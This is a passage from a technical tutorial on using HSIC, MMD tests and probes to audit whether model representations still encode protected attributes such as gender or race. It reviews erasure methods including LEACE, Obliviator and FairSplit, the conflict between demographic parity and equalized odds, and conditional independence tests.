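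The second disagreement is partly due to the use of accuracy. Suppose the representation splits the sentiment tweets into two halves, and the majority group accounts for 55% of the tweets in one half and 71% in the other. The best classifier still predicts the majority group for every tweet and scores 63%, the same as without Z. But the 16-point difference is more than five standard errors in a sample of 1,000, so a dependence test would easily detect it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each group, would rise above 50% here if the probe's decision threshold could be adjusted.

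Probes can also miss an attribute that is easy to recover. Akbari and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to lower the HSIC between gender and BERT's representations of biographies. Neural-network probes then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. When the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. Compression cannot add information about gender, so the earlier probes had trained badly.

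### HSIC as a training penalty

HSIC can also serve as a training objective. A developer adds λ·HSIC to the model's ordinary loss, and the weight λ sets how strongly training favors lower dependence over accuracy. Unlike adversarial training, this needs no second network, because a computer can calculate the gradient directly from the HSIC formula.

*Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay et al., 2017) was an early use of this idea. It added an HSIC term between a model's predictions and the protected attributes to regression and dimension-reduction problems. Because HSIC accepts vectors, one term could cover several attributes at once. The solutions required only a matrix inversion or an eigenvalue calculation.

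HSIC can also screen a dataset before any training. An analyst computes it between each input column and the protected attribute, then inspects or drops the columns with the highest values. This reverses the feature selection of Song and colleagues. Checking one column at a time likewise misses columns that reveal the attribute only in combination.

Later methods apply the penalty inside the model. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) learns to transform both vectors. Its objective rewards dependence on the target label and agreement between image and caption, and penalises dependence on the protected attribute. Holding one transformation fixed gives an exact solution for the other, so the method alternates between them. Training on a dataset of celebrity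 photos took 222 seconds, compared with 20,602 for the slowest alternative.

The dependence measure is a simplified HSIC:

Dep(Z, A) = sum of Cov(Zⱼ, β(A))² over all coordinates Zⱼ and a set of functions β

The functions β can be nonlinear in A, but Dep uses the new coordinates Zⱼ without transforming them. With two groups, Dep is therefore zero whenever the groups have the same mean vector. A Dep of zero does not imply that Z and A are independent, though Dehdashtian and colleagues treat it that way. In the four-person example, Dep is zero even though Z² equals A.

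FairerCLIP did make predictions more equal. The task was to predict whether a person in a photo has high cheekbones, with sex as the protected attribute. An ordinary linear classifier on features from the larger of two CLIP models had a 14-point gap in true-positive rates between the sexes. FairerCLIP reduced the gap to 0.005 points, and overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.8%. These figures measure only predictions, so sex could still be readable from the vectors.

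FairSplit, a method by Shkabrii and colleagues, sorts the coordinates of a representation into two sets. The classifier uses only the first set, which they call the Fair Space. A coordinate goes into the Fair Space if it varies less within outcome classes than within protected groups. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the protected attribute and raises the HSIC between the other set and the attribute, so that the other set can hold the information about the attribute.

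They tested the parts of the method separately on celebrity photos that annotators had labelled as attractive or not. Without debiasing, the gap in positive predictions between men and women was 52.8 points. Penalising HSIC on the full representation reduced it to 26.6 points, and the complete method reduced it to 18.3. The gap also depended heavily on the kernel. At the same penalty weight, it was 18.6 points with a Matérn kernel and 35.4 with a Laplacian kernel. Changing the Gaussian bandwidth from 5 to 2 raised the gap from 18.3 to 24.7 points.

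MMD-B-Fair, by Deka and Sutherland (2023), penalises the power of a test instead of the statistic. It learns features that make the protected groups hard to tell apart with an MMD test but keep the target classes distinguishable. Xu and colleagues could maximise power by maximising the signal-to-noise ratio, because the rejection threshold hardly matters when the signal is strong. The threshold matters much more when the signal is close to zero, and it is hard to calculate in that case. Deka and Sutherland therefore split the data into blocks and average the MMD estimates, which makes the statistic approximately normal and the threshold easy to calculate. A model cannot lower this penalty by multiplying the kernel by a constant, because that does not change the power.

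### Why the training kernel makes a weak audit

If a model has been trained to lower HSIC, a low value mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. One problem, also seen with LEACE, is that the value is lowest on the training data. Measuring HSIC on held-out data solves this, but not a second problem. Training removes the differences that strongly affect HSIC under the chosen kernel, but it may leave the others because removing them would barely lower the value.

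In the 400-person example, HSIC is 0.044 with a bandwidth of 1, so removing the dependence lowers a loss with λ = 5 by 0.22. With a bandwidth of 10, HSIC is 0.0000093, and removing the dependence lowers the loss by less than 0.00005. Almost any gain in task accuracy from keeping the attribute would outweigh that reduction, so the model would keep it, even though a classifier could recover it perfectly. HSIC would then also be extremely low in an audit on new people that used the same bandwidth.

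A model can also lower HSIC without removing any information, by shrinking Z while the bandwidth stays fixed. Two recent methods prevent this by rescaling every person's vector to the same length before calculating the penalty. Resetting the bandwidth to the median distance has a similar effect. Neither fix helps with dependence that the kernel barely detects at any scale used in training.

FairSplit shows how much protected information can remain after training with an HSIC penalty. Shkabrii and colleagues applied FairSplit to features from a frozen CLIP model for four tasks, then trained probes to predict gender from the Fair Space. Linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 50–64%, but neural-network probes reached 89–97%. The training used a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect every kind of dependence, but a wide one mostly detects differences in means and would produce this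 pattern. A penalty weight too low to force complete removal could also have contributed.

In the model for the attractiveness task, even a linear probe recovered gender from the Fair Space 88.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% from the full representation of the model without debiasing. The penalty cut the parity gap by roughly two-thirds but left gender as easy to recover as before.

The same paper compared methods on census records, where the task was to predict income. MMD-B-Fair's penalty is designed to defeat an MMD test, but it had almost no effect on how well neural probes could recover gender. Their balanced accuracy was 79.3% with MMD-B-Fair and 79.1% for the model without debiasing. For linear probes, the figures were 68.9% and 71.7%. Each method used the settings that gave the smallest parity gap while keeping at least 95% of the original predictive performance, so stronger settings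 might have hidden more.

An auditor can make the audit more independent of training by using standardised coordinates, a different family of kernels, and bandwidths much narrower and wider than those used in training. Switching from a Gaussian to a Matérn kernel with a similar bandwidth would add little, since FairSplit gave nearly identical results with both. Using probes is a bigger change, because their weights adapt to whatever information about the protected attribute the penalty left in the representation.

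### Erasing an attribute in a kernel's feature space

Kernels can also be used to erase a protected attribute. Methods such as INLP and LEACE stop linear classifiers from recovering the attribute from Z. A kernel's features include nonlinear functions of Z, so applying linear erasure to those features seems as if it should stop nonlinear classifiers too. Kernelized concept erasure and kSAL, a kernel version of spectral attribute removal, both follow this reasoning.

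Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen feature space. The four-person example shows why. Take the kernel with features (z, z²):

- The four people have features (0, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1).
- The mean of z is the same in both groups, but the mean of z² is 0 in one and 1 in the other.
- Linear erasure deletes the z² direction and leaves z, which is 0, 0, −1 and 1.

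The method leaves the representation unchanged. No linear classifier can recover A from it, but a classifier that squares the representation recovers A every time.

A richer kernel does not solve this problem. With a characteristic kernel, equal mean features imply independence if the features come from actual data points. After a projection, the vectors are no longer the features of any data point, so equal means show only that linear classifiers fail. Akbari and colleagues note that equal means would imply independence if the features were approximately Gaussian, since uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. However, an attacker can always apply a second nonlinear function to the erased vectors.

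An HSIC audit should apply a new characteristic kernel to the erased feature vectors, because a linear kernel would only repeat the erasure method's own calculation.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to make an attribute unrecoverable even after such a second transformation. It works on finished representations in rounds of two steps each.

In the first step, a small neural network transforms the current representation into Z. Its loss is

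HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁·HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂·HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃·HSIC(Z, Y)

where X is the original representation, Xᵢ is the input to this round and Y is the true outcome. The τs are weights. The first term removes information about the attribute, and the others preserve information that is useful for the task. The last term is optional, and Akbari and colleagues call erasure with it supervised. They keep X and Xᵢ even when Y is available because HSIC adds many patterns of dependence into one number, and training could sacrifice a weak pattern without much effect on the total. A pattern that is weak in relation to Y may be stronger in relation to X.

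The second step is to find functions of Z in the kernel's function space that covary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with every function of A. This eigenvalue problem has an exact solution. The values of the best functions become the representation for the next round. At one intermediate stage, only three functions were left, so each biography was represented by three numbers.

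The rounds are important. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the first step's loss, gender accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance, whether the network had one hidden layer or four.

They tested Obliviator on the biographies and the two sets of tweets, using representations from BERT (both as released and fine-tuned on the task), GPT-2, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. As probes, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers three times and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel under seven settings. The reported leakage is the highest accuracy among these ten runs.

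For fine-tuned BERT with supervised erasure, probes could still predict race 12 points above chance on the mention tweets and 13 points above on the sentiment tweets, and gender 14 points above on the biographies, even after the best earlier method. With BERT as released and no outcome labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points respectively. The earlier methods included INLP, kSAL, an adversarial method and two methods that spread representations out within groups. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on all three datasets in both settings.

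The last part of the erasure takes the longest. Without outcome labels, erasing gender from BERT's biography representations took 483 seconds, of which 324 were spent lowering gender accuracy from 60% to chance. How much task accuracy falls depends on how strongly the attribute and the outcome are related. In a sentiment experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets. With equal shares, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

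The claim of full erasure depends on the probe results. Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, and neither recovered more than the main probes did. As erasure progressed, the five-layer network could no longer fit even its training data much better than chance, which is stronger evidence than poor accuracy on new data. Akbari and colleagues also argue that minimising HSIC enforces independence, which would be true if the population HSIC under a characteristic kernel reached exactly zero. But training minimises a finite-sample estimate and approximates the Gaussian kernel with 1,500 to 6,000 random features. No fixed, finite set of features can distinguish all distributions, so even an HSIC of zero on those features would not prove independence. They acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

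### A guarantee with conditions

A later paper, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offers a partial answer. It trains an encoder to turn the original representation X into a code Z of 512 numbers, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute label A. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ·HSIC(Z, A). Since the decoder receives A separately, Z does not need to contain it.

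The main theorem assumes that A and some other content U determine X, that different combinations of A and U give different X, and that U is independent of A. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z retains all the information in U, and no other deterministic representation independent of A retains more information about X.

The theorem thus assumes that Z and A are independent. The proof usefully shows that a representation meeting both conditions has lost nothing else, but it does not show that training will reach independence, as the paper acknowledges. The assumption about U is also unrealistic for the biographies, because U would include occupation, which is related to gender. As dependence between U and A increased in a simulation, probes for A stayed near chance, while the code gradually lost the part of U related to A.

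On BERT's biography representations, the method kept occupation accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was around 56%. Obliviator kept it at about 61% with outcome labels and 56% without them. These results come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do worse.

The permutation tests in the earlier table came from this method. They used held-out tweets and an exact kernel matrix instead of random features, but the same type of kernel as the training penalty. Passing with 1,000 tweets is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The rejections with 5,000 are more informative, because the test found dependence under conditions that favoured the model. HSIC was still at least 84 times lower than before for the mention tweets and 67 times lower for the sentiment tweets.

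Cerrato and colleagues tested the removal of protected attributes on a much larger scale. They fitted about 225,000 models, then ran about 110,000 automated searches over many types of classifier to recover the attribute. They concluded that deterministic methods without rounding have serious difficulty removing it, even when the representations look fair at first. This agrees with their theorem about networks that lose no information. The theorem need not apply to Obliviator and the 512-number code, because they reduce the number of dimensions, but a smaller vector can still encode a single yes-or-no attribute.

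### Reading the two results together

If the HSIC test rejects independence and a probe beats chance on new people, the representation still depends on the attribute. The probe's accuracy is the more useful number to report because it is a lower limit on how accurately someone could recover the attribute. A low HSIC value does not make that accuracy less concerning, as the 768-coordinate examples showed.

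If HSIC rejects independence but the probe is at chance, the size of HSIC helps explain why. With two equal groups, a population HSIC of 0.01 guarantees that some classifier is right at least 60% of the time, so a probe at 50% has failed. The auditor should try other probes, compress the representation first and check that the same probes work before debiasing. A value of 0.00001 guarantees only 50.3%. If a very large sample leads to rejection at that value, the dependence could be too weak for anyone to exploit, or it could be strong but barely detected by the kernel.

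If a probe beats chance when HSIC finds nothing, the protected attribute and the representation are still dependent, and the HSIC test lacked the power to detect it. This holds only if no one appears in both the training and test data, and the auditor must first allow for the number of probes tried. With 1,000 test people and two equal groups, the accuracy of one useless probe has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the best of ten independent ones would score about 52.4% on average. Shuffling the test labels repeatedly and recording the best of the ten accuracies each time gives a fair threshold. Reporting the highest accuracy without this correction makes a debiasing method look slightly worse than it is, so the omission does not weaken Obliviator's claim.

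When neither HSIC nor the probes detect the protected attribute, the conclusion depends on what each could have detected. The auditor can test both by adding a known difference between groups to the held-out representations while keeping the group means equal. The auditor also needs to know how the model was trained. If training penalised HSIC with a similar kernel, the HSIC result adds little, and almost all the evidence for erasure comes from the probes. If training used an adversary, a probe with the adversary's architecture provides weaker evidence, and HSIC with several bandwidths is the more independent check.

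## Dependence overall and dependence among people with the same outcome

The tests so far check for dependence between Z and A across everyone in the sample. An auditor can instead check for it among people with the same true outcome Y, for example, only among surgeons or only among patients with a disease. The two tests correspond to different fairness criteria, and a representation can pass either one while failing the other.

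### What each kind of independence guarantees

As mentioned earlier, overall independence gives demographic parity, and independence given Y gives equalized odds. The proof takes one line each. Suppose the model makes a positive decision exactly when Z falls in some set S, and write ⊥ for "is independent of":

- If Z ⊥ A, then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = P(Z ∈ S), which is the same for every group.
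- If Z ⊥ A given Y, then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = y), which is the same for every group with outcome y.

The argument for testing overall independence rests on three assumptions: that the decision depends only on Z, that the audited population resembles the one in which the model will operate, and that demographic parity is the right criterion. The first assumption fails if someone sets different thresholds for different groups, or if later layers receive information that bypasses the audited vector, such as the vectors at other positions in a text. The third assumption is the most contested.

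### Why a useful representation rarely satisfies both

Let π₁ and π₀ be the base rates, meaning the shares of groups 1 and 0 with a positive outcome. If Z ⊥ A given Y, then for any set S

P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = (π₁ − π₀) · [P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1) − P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0)]

Overall independence requires the left side to be zero for every S, so either the base rates are equal, or Z has the same distribution for both outcomes and cannot help predict Y.

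*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends this incompatibility to more than two outcomes, where it has exceptions. For example, suppose men and women are equally likely to work in medicine, but most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. A representation that records only whether someone works in medicine is independent of gender, both overall and within each occupation, yet still helps predict occupation.

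The same calculation with kernel features gives the HSIC to expect when the outcome explains all the dependence. The MMD between the groups then equals |π₁ − π₀| times the MMD between people with positive and negative outcomes. If the base rates are 60% and 30% and the squared MMD between the outcomes is 0.4, the squared MMD between the groups is 0.3² × 0.4 = 0.036. With groups of equal size, HSIC is then 0.0045, compared with about 0.0002 for shuffled labels in a sample of 1,000 people. An overall HSIC test would therefore reject independence decisively, even though Z contains no information about A beyond what Y implies.

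Demographic parity also limits accuracy. Let q be the shared rate of positive decisions. A group's error rate is at least the difference between q and its base rate, so the two error rates satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With base rates of 60% and 30%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, and all of that error can be in one group.

The formula for the rate of positive decisions also gives the size of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the same amount J in both groups. Under demographic parity, both rates must then be higher by |π₁ − π₀|·J in the group with the lower base rate. With J = 0.6 and the base rates above, this difference is 18 percentage points. If the base rates differ by only 2 points, it is about 1 point, and the choice between the criteria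 hardly matters.

### The exclusive-or case

The earlier coin-flip example shows that the two kinds of independence are not equivalent, even when base rates are equal. He and colleagues use a version in which Z is 1 if the flips Y and A differ and 0 if they match, written Z = Y xor A.

| Y | A | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since Z is independent of A, HSIC(Z, A) is zero under any kernel, so changing the bandwidth, increasing the sample size or learning the kernel would not reveal a problem. But Z equals A among people with Y = 0 and is the opposite of A among people with Y = 1. With a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC within each outcome group is 0.25, the maximum.

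A classifier that predicts Ŷ = Z satisfies demographic parity, since it gives a positive decision to half of each group. It is right about everyone with A = 0 and wrong about everyone with A = 1. It is no better than guessing overall, so nobody would deploy it, but a model could have a milder version of the same problem, predicting well for one group and poorly for the other.

In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) combine an ordinary HSIC test with a conditional test to audit rankings of people. They condition on legitimate input features, such as work experience, and not on the outcome. If only the ordinary test rejects, they conclude that the attribute affects the ranking through those features. If both reject, they infer a direct influence. They call it causally impossible for only the conditional test to reject.

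That conclusion assumes that separate influences never cancel exactly, as they do in the exclusive-or case. This assumption is often reasonable for unaltered data, but it is less safe after debiasing, because training Z to be independent of A overall rewards the model for making such influences cancel.

### Enforcing each kind of independence

Parikh and colleagues enforced both kinds of independence and measured the effects on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with sex, race or an area's racial composition as the protected attribute. In the tabular data, they equalized the groups' base rates, left them unchanged, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. To match the groups' distributions of Z, they transformed the data with fair normalizing flows. They did 1,800 training runs on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays.

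The results below are for the condition with half of those positive cases removed. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with marginal alignment, which matches the groups' overall distributions. The last column shows results with conditional alignment, which matches the groups' distributions within each outcome.

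| Dataset | Probe AUROC, everyone | Probe AUROC, same outcome | Equalized-odds gap | Gap, conditional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.01 |
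| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema (X-ray) | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.63 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal alignment brought the probe close to chance and cut the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose to six times its original size. Among people with the same outcome, the attribute became slightly easier to recover. An audit using overall HSIC would probably have shown a large improvement. With the natural base rates, marginal alignment still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27, so the artificial base rates were not the only cause of the gap.

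However, the equalized-odds gap fell on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. The theory rules out a gap of exactly zero when base rates differ and the predictions are informative, but it allows the gap to shrink. The ordinary X-ray models encoded sex almost perfectly, even among patients with the same diagnosis, and marginal alignment removed much of this within-diagnosis dependence. In six of the seven rows, all but Adult, the equalized-odds gap moved in the same direction as the probe's AUROC among people with the same outcome. Seven datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the within-outcome measurement is more informative about error rates than the overall one.

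Marginal alignment lowered the task AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data and by 0.01 on the X-rays. Conditional alignment lowered it by at most 0.03, but failed on Communities and Crime, where one of the groups it had to align had fewer than 80 rows. Neither method achieved exact independence. After an adjustment for imperfect parity, none of the 2,040 evaluations violated the accuracy bound. The bound is a theorem, so this only confirms that the code worked.

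Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates and evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Changing the base rates doesn't change the conditional distributions as long as people with a given outcome in a given group look the same as before. A within-outcome HSIC result can therefore still hold after base rates change, but an overall result is no longer valid.

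If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it, a representation that records severity depends on sex among patients with the disease. Making it conditionally independent of sex would require giving the same vectors to patients with different severity. Rejecting independence within an outcome group therefore doesn't always indicate unfairness, and an auditor who has severity scores should condition on them too. Giving risk scores the same distribution across groups, conditional on the outcome, also generally conflicts with calibration by group.

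The case for conditioning is strongest when the attribute and the outcome are related only in the training data. In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell crosses from squares in images where every cross was green and every square violet. In the test images, colour and shape were unrelated. Accuracy was 81.9% without debiasing, 74.4% with a penalty on the HSIC between representation and colour, and 84.6% with a conditional version of the penalty, given the shape. When the networks had to classify colour instead, with shape as the attribute to ignore, accuracy was 79.1% without debiasing, 59.0% with the ordinary penalty and 86.8% with the conditional one. The ordinary penalty discouraged the network from learning the label, because in the training data any representation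 of the label also depended on the attribute.

### Erased image embeddings

He and colleagues studied the same conflict for LEACE, which sets the covariance between Z and A to zero. That covariance has two parts:

Cov(Z, A) = average of Cov(Z, A | Y) + Cov(E[Z | Y], E[A | Y])

The second part, which comes from the outcome, is nonzero whenever Y shifts the mean of Z and is associated with A. If the total is still zero, the first part must cancel the second, so some linear dependence on A remains among people with the same outcome. The identity also holds for kernel features, so an overall HSIC of zero has the same consequence.

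The test used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes. In each of 85 attribute pairs, one attribute served as the outcome and the other as the protected attribute. After LEACE, classifiers given both the vectors and the outcome recovered the protected attribute within outcome groups with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on which of four image models produced the vectors.

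Neural networks that were not given the outcome still reached 0.863 to 0.903, so the figures are high mainly because LEACE protects only against linear classifiers, not because of conditioning. Linear classifiers better isolate the effect of conditioning. With vectors from one of the models, CLIP, a linear classifier given the outcome averaged 0.579 within outcome groups, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. Conditioning therefore exposed additional leakage, but a modest amount for most pairs.

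The hospital example, which is more serious, used 19,237 chest X-rays from New Zealand. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

After LEACE, the vectors still revealed the protected attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, where an attacker scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Two common audits did not detect this. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the best attack on new images without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone. Erasure also made the diagnosis harder to read from the vectors, so an attacker who has only the vectors can score below 0.886 while still using information beyond the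 diagnosis.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, uses the LEACE formula with a different projection P. It removes the directions in which Z covaries with A among people with Y = 0 and among people with Y = 1, and leaves the covariance that comes from the outcome. For a linear classifier of collapsed lungs, LEACE lowered AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, while task-conditional LEACE lowered it only to 0.865. Leakage within diagnosis groups was about the same, at 0.767.

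Task-conditional LEACE therefore preserved usefulness without improving protection against nonlinear attackers. Neural networks that predicted the diagnosis gained little from it, because ordinary LEACE had lowered their performance by only 0.021. On CelebA, the advantage was concentrated among strongly associated pairs and was not significant across all 85 pairs after correction for multiple tests. An overall audit would also have misleadingly ranked task-conditional LEACE as the leakier method. Without the diagnosis, the attack reached 0.857 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.804 after ordinary LEACE, although the two leaked equally within diagnosis groups.

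Another debiasing method made it easier to detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube from each image's vector, including the part due to the diagnosis. This shifts the vectors of patients with a tube relative to those of other patients with the same diagnosis, and attackers can use that shift to tell them apart. For neural-network attackers, the AUROC within diagnosis groups was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original vectors.

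### Running HSIC within outcome groups

If Y has only a few values, the conditional test needs no new theory:

1. Divide the sample by Y and calculate the unbiased HSIC estimate separately in each outcome group.
2. Average the estimates, weighting each by the number of people in the group.
3. Shuffle the attribute labels within each outcome group, never across groups, and repeat the calculation.
4. Calculate the p-value from the shuffled averages as before.

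If Z ⊥ A given Y, every reassignment of A within an outcome group is equally likely, so the test keeps its exact false-alarm rate. Shuffling A across outcome groups would remove the association between A and Y, which conditional independence allows. The auditor should also report each group's result, because a combined result can hide strong dependence in a small group when another group is much larger. For binary decisions, dependence among people with Y = 1 can make true-positive rates differ across protected groups, and dependence among people with Y = 0 can do the same for false-positive rates.

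Testing within outcome groups reduces power. In the earlier power example, a test on 1,000 people had about 95% power. Suppose those people fall into ten equal outcome groups with the same dependence in each. A separate test in one group of 100 has 25% power, even before correcting for ten tests. Testing the average of the ten estimates instead gives about 80% power.

Rare combinations of outcome and attribute cause more trouble than the number of outcomes. In each test portion of the hospital data, 3,208 images showed no collapsed lung, and only 34 of those showed a tube. Comparing the images with and without a tube is therefore about as precise as comparing two groups of 67. The factor 2p²(1 − p)² in HSIC is also more than 500 times smaller in this outcome group than it would be if the two attribute groups were equal in size, so the auditor should compare squared MMD, not HSIC, across outcome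 groups.

### Continuous outcomes

For an outcome such as income or blood pressure, nearly everyone has a different value of Y, so there are too few people with the same value to shuffle among. Dividing Y into ranges and shuffling within each one is a rough solution, because Y still varies within a range and can still relate Z to A, which produces false alarms. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each.

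The usual kernel method is the kernel conditional independence test, or KCI, which Zhang (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, describes. It predicts the kernel features of Z from Y, does the same for A, and tests whether the prediction errors are related. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be person i's errors for Z and A, and let m be a kernel on Y. The statistic is the average over pairs of people of

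m(yᵢ, yⱼ) · ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ · ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

The kernel m gives more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. Without it, opposite patterns could cancel, for instance if a coordinate of Z were higher for women at low incomes and lower for women at high incomes. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bandwidth suited to the predictions can be a poor choice for m. Choosing m to maximise power helps detect real dependence but can also pick up errors in the predictions.

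These errors matter because no conditional independence test comes with a general guarantee. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous Y, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than rejecting at random. The theorem still applies when A is binary, but not when Y is.

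Suppose the thirtieth decimal digit of the outcome Y affects both the representation Z and the protected attribute A. Z and A are independent given the exact value of Y, but no realistic sample could distinguish this case from one where they are dependent given Y. An auditor therefore has to assume that the distributions of Z and A change smoothly with Y.

The false-alarm rate can be too high even for smooth relationships. In simulations by He, Pogodin and colleagues with 200 observations for fitting the predictions and 200 for testing, KCI tests with a nominal 5% level wrongly rejected conditional independence 10% of the time in one setting and 21% in another. The errors in predicting Z and A both tend to vary smoothly with Y, so the errors can look related. Enlarging only the test sample makes false alarms more common, because the threshold shrinks while the prediction errors stay the same.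 Ferrara and colleagues also found that KCI rejected independence when they replaced the protected attribute with random noise.

*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by fitting one of the predictions twice, on separate halves of the data, so that its errors are less likely to reinforce one another. It also uses extra data for the other prediction, which suits an audit because a developer often has many records with Z and Y but no attribute label, and these can improve the prediction of Z from Y.

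They applied the tests to car insurance prices in four US states. To remove any real dependence, they shuffled prices among drivers with similar risk, and both KCI and their version kept the false-alarm rate near 5%. On the original data, both tests detected that prices depended on whether the neighbourhood had a large minority population, after accounting for the driver's risk.

KCI is also slow. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a 2026 survey, reports that it takes around n³ operations, compared with n² for HSIC, and describes faster versions that use random features. For audits that continue as new data arrive, *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a test whose excess false alarms stay limited over a fixed period if the predictions are accurate enough. When the outcome is naturally yes-or-no,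 such as whether a borrower repaid, the within-group permutation test is safer than any of these.

### When overall independence is the better target

Bias in the outcome labels is a reason to prefer marginal to conditional alignment, although Parikh and colleagues see no reason to do so when labels are available. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified for a job, but past recruiters recorded half of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 50% for men and 25% for women. A representation that exactly reproduces the recorded outcome has zero HSIC with gender within each outcome group, so it passes the conditional test. With equal numbers of men and women and the equal-values kernel, its overall HSIC is 0.016, and a moderately large sample would reveal the dependence. The bound on error rates is also no objection to demographic parity here, because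 disagreement with the recruiters counts as error in that bound.

An accurate outcome can also reflect a difference that the decision should ignore. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where pregnancy makes the true outcome depend on sex. They note that their argument for conditioning does not cover this case. A test that conditions on the outcome treats the resulting difference as legitimate, so it is of little use to an employer who must not penalise women for pregnancy.

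Testing overall independence is also useful when future uses are unknown, because it gives demographic parity for any task, whereas independence given one outcome guarantees equalized odds only for that outcome. If a hospital tests its vectors separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the result guarantees nothing about heart disease predictions that a recipient later makes from the same vectors. Overall independence does not protect privacy when the vectors are shared, however, because in the exclusive-or case a recipient who learns Y can work out A.

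Sometimes the outcome is missing for some people. For example, a lender knows whether approved applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A within-outcome test then covers only the applicants the lender approved, while the overall test can use everyone.

The choice between the overall and within-outcome tests therefore depends on how much the auditor trusts the recorded outcome and whether a difference in that outcome justifies a difference in treatment. The auditor cannot settle either question with HSIC. If both tests are feasible, the auditor can report both results and compare the overall squared MMD with the value that the base rates alone would produce.

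## Does residual dependence predict unfair decisions by classifiers?

An auditor who can run a finished classifier on labelled data can measure its parity and equalized-odds gaps without HSIC. Measuring dependence in the representation is more useful if it predicts gaps that nobody can observe yet, such as those of classifiers that other teams will later train on the same vectors.

### A bound on the gap in average scores

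Suppose a classifier gives each person the score f(Z), where f belongs to the kernel's function space and has norm B. By the reproducing property, the average of f over a group is its inner product with that group's mean features, so

|E[f(Z) | A = 1] − E[f(Z) | A = 0]| = |⟨f, μ₁ − μ₀⟩| ≤ B·MMD

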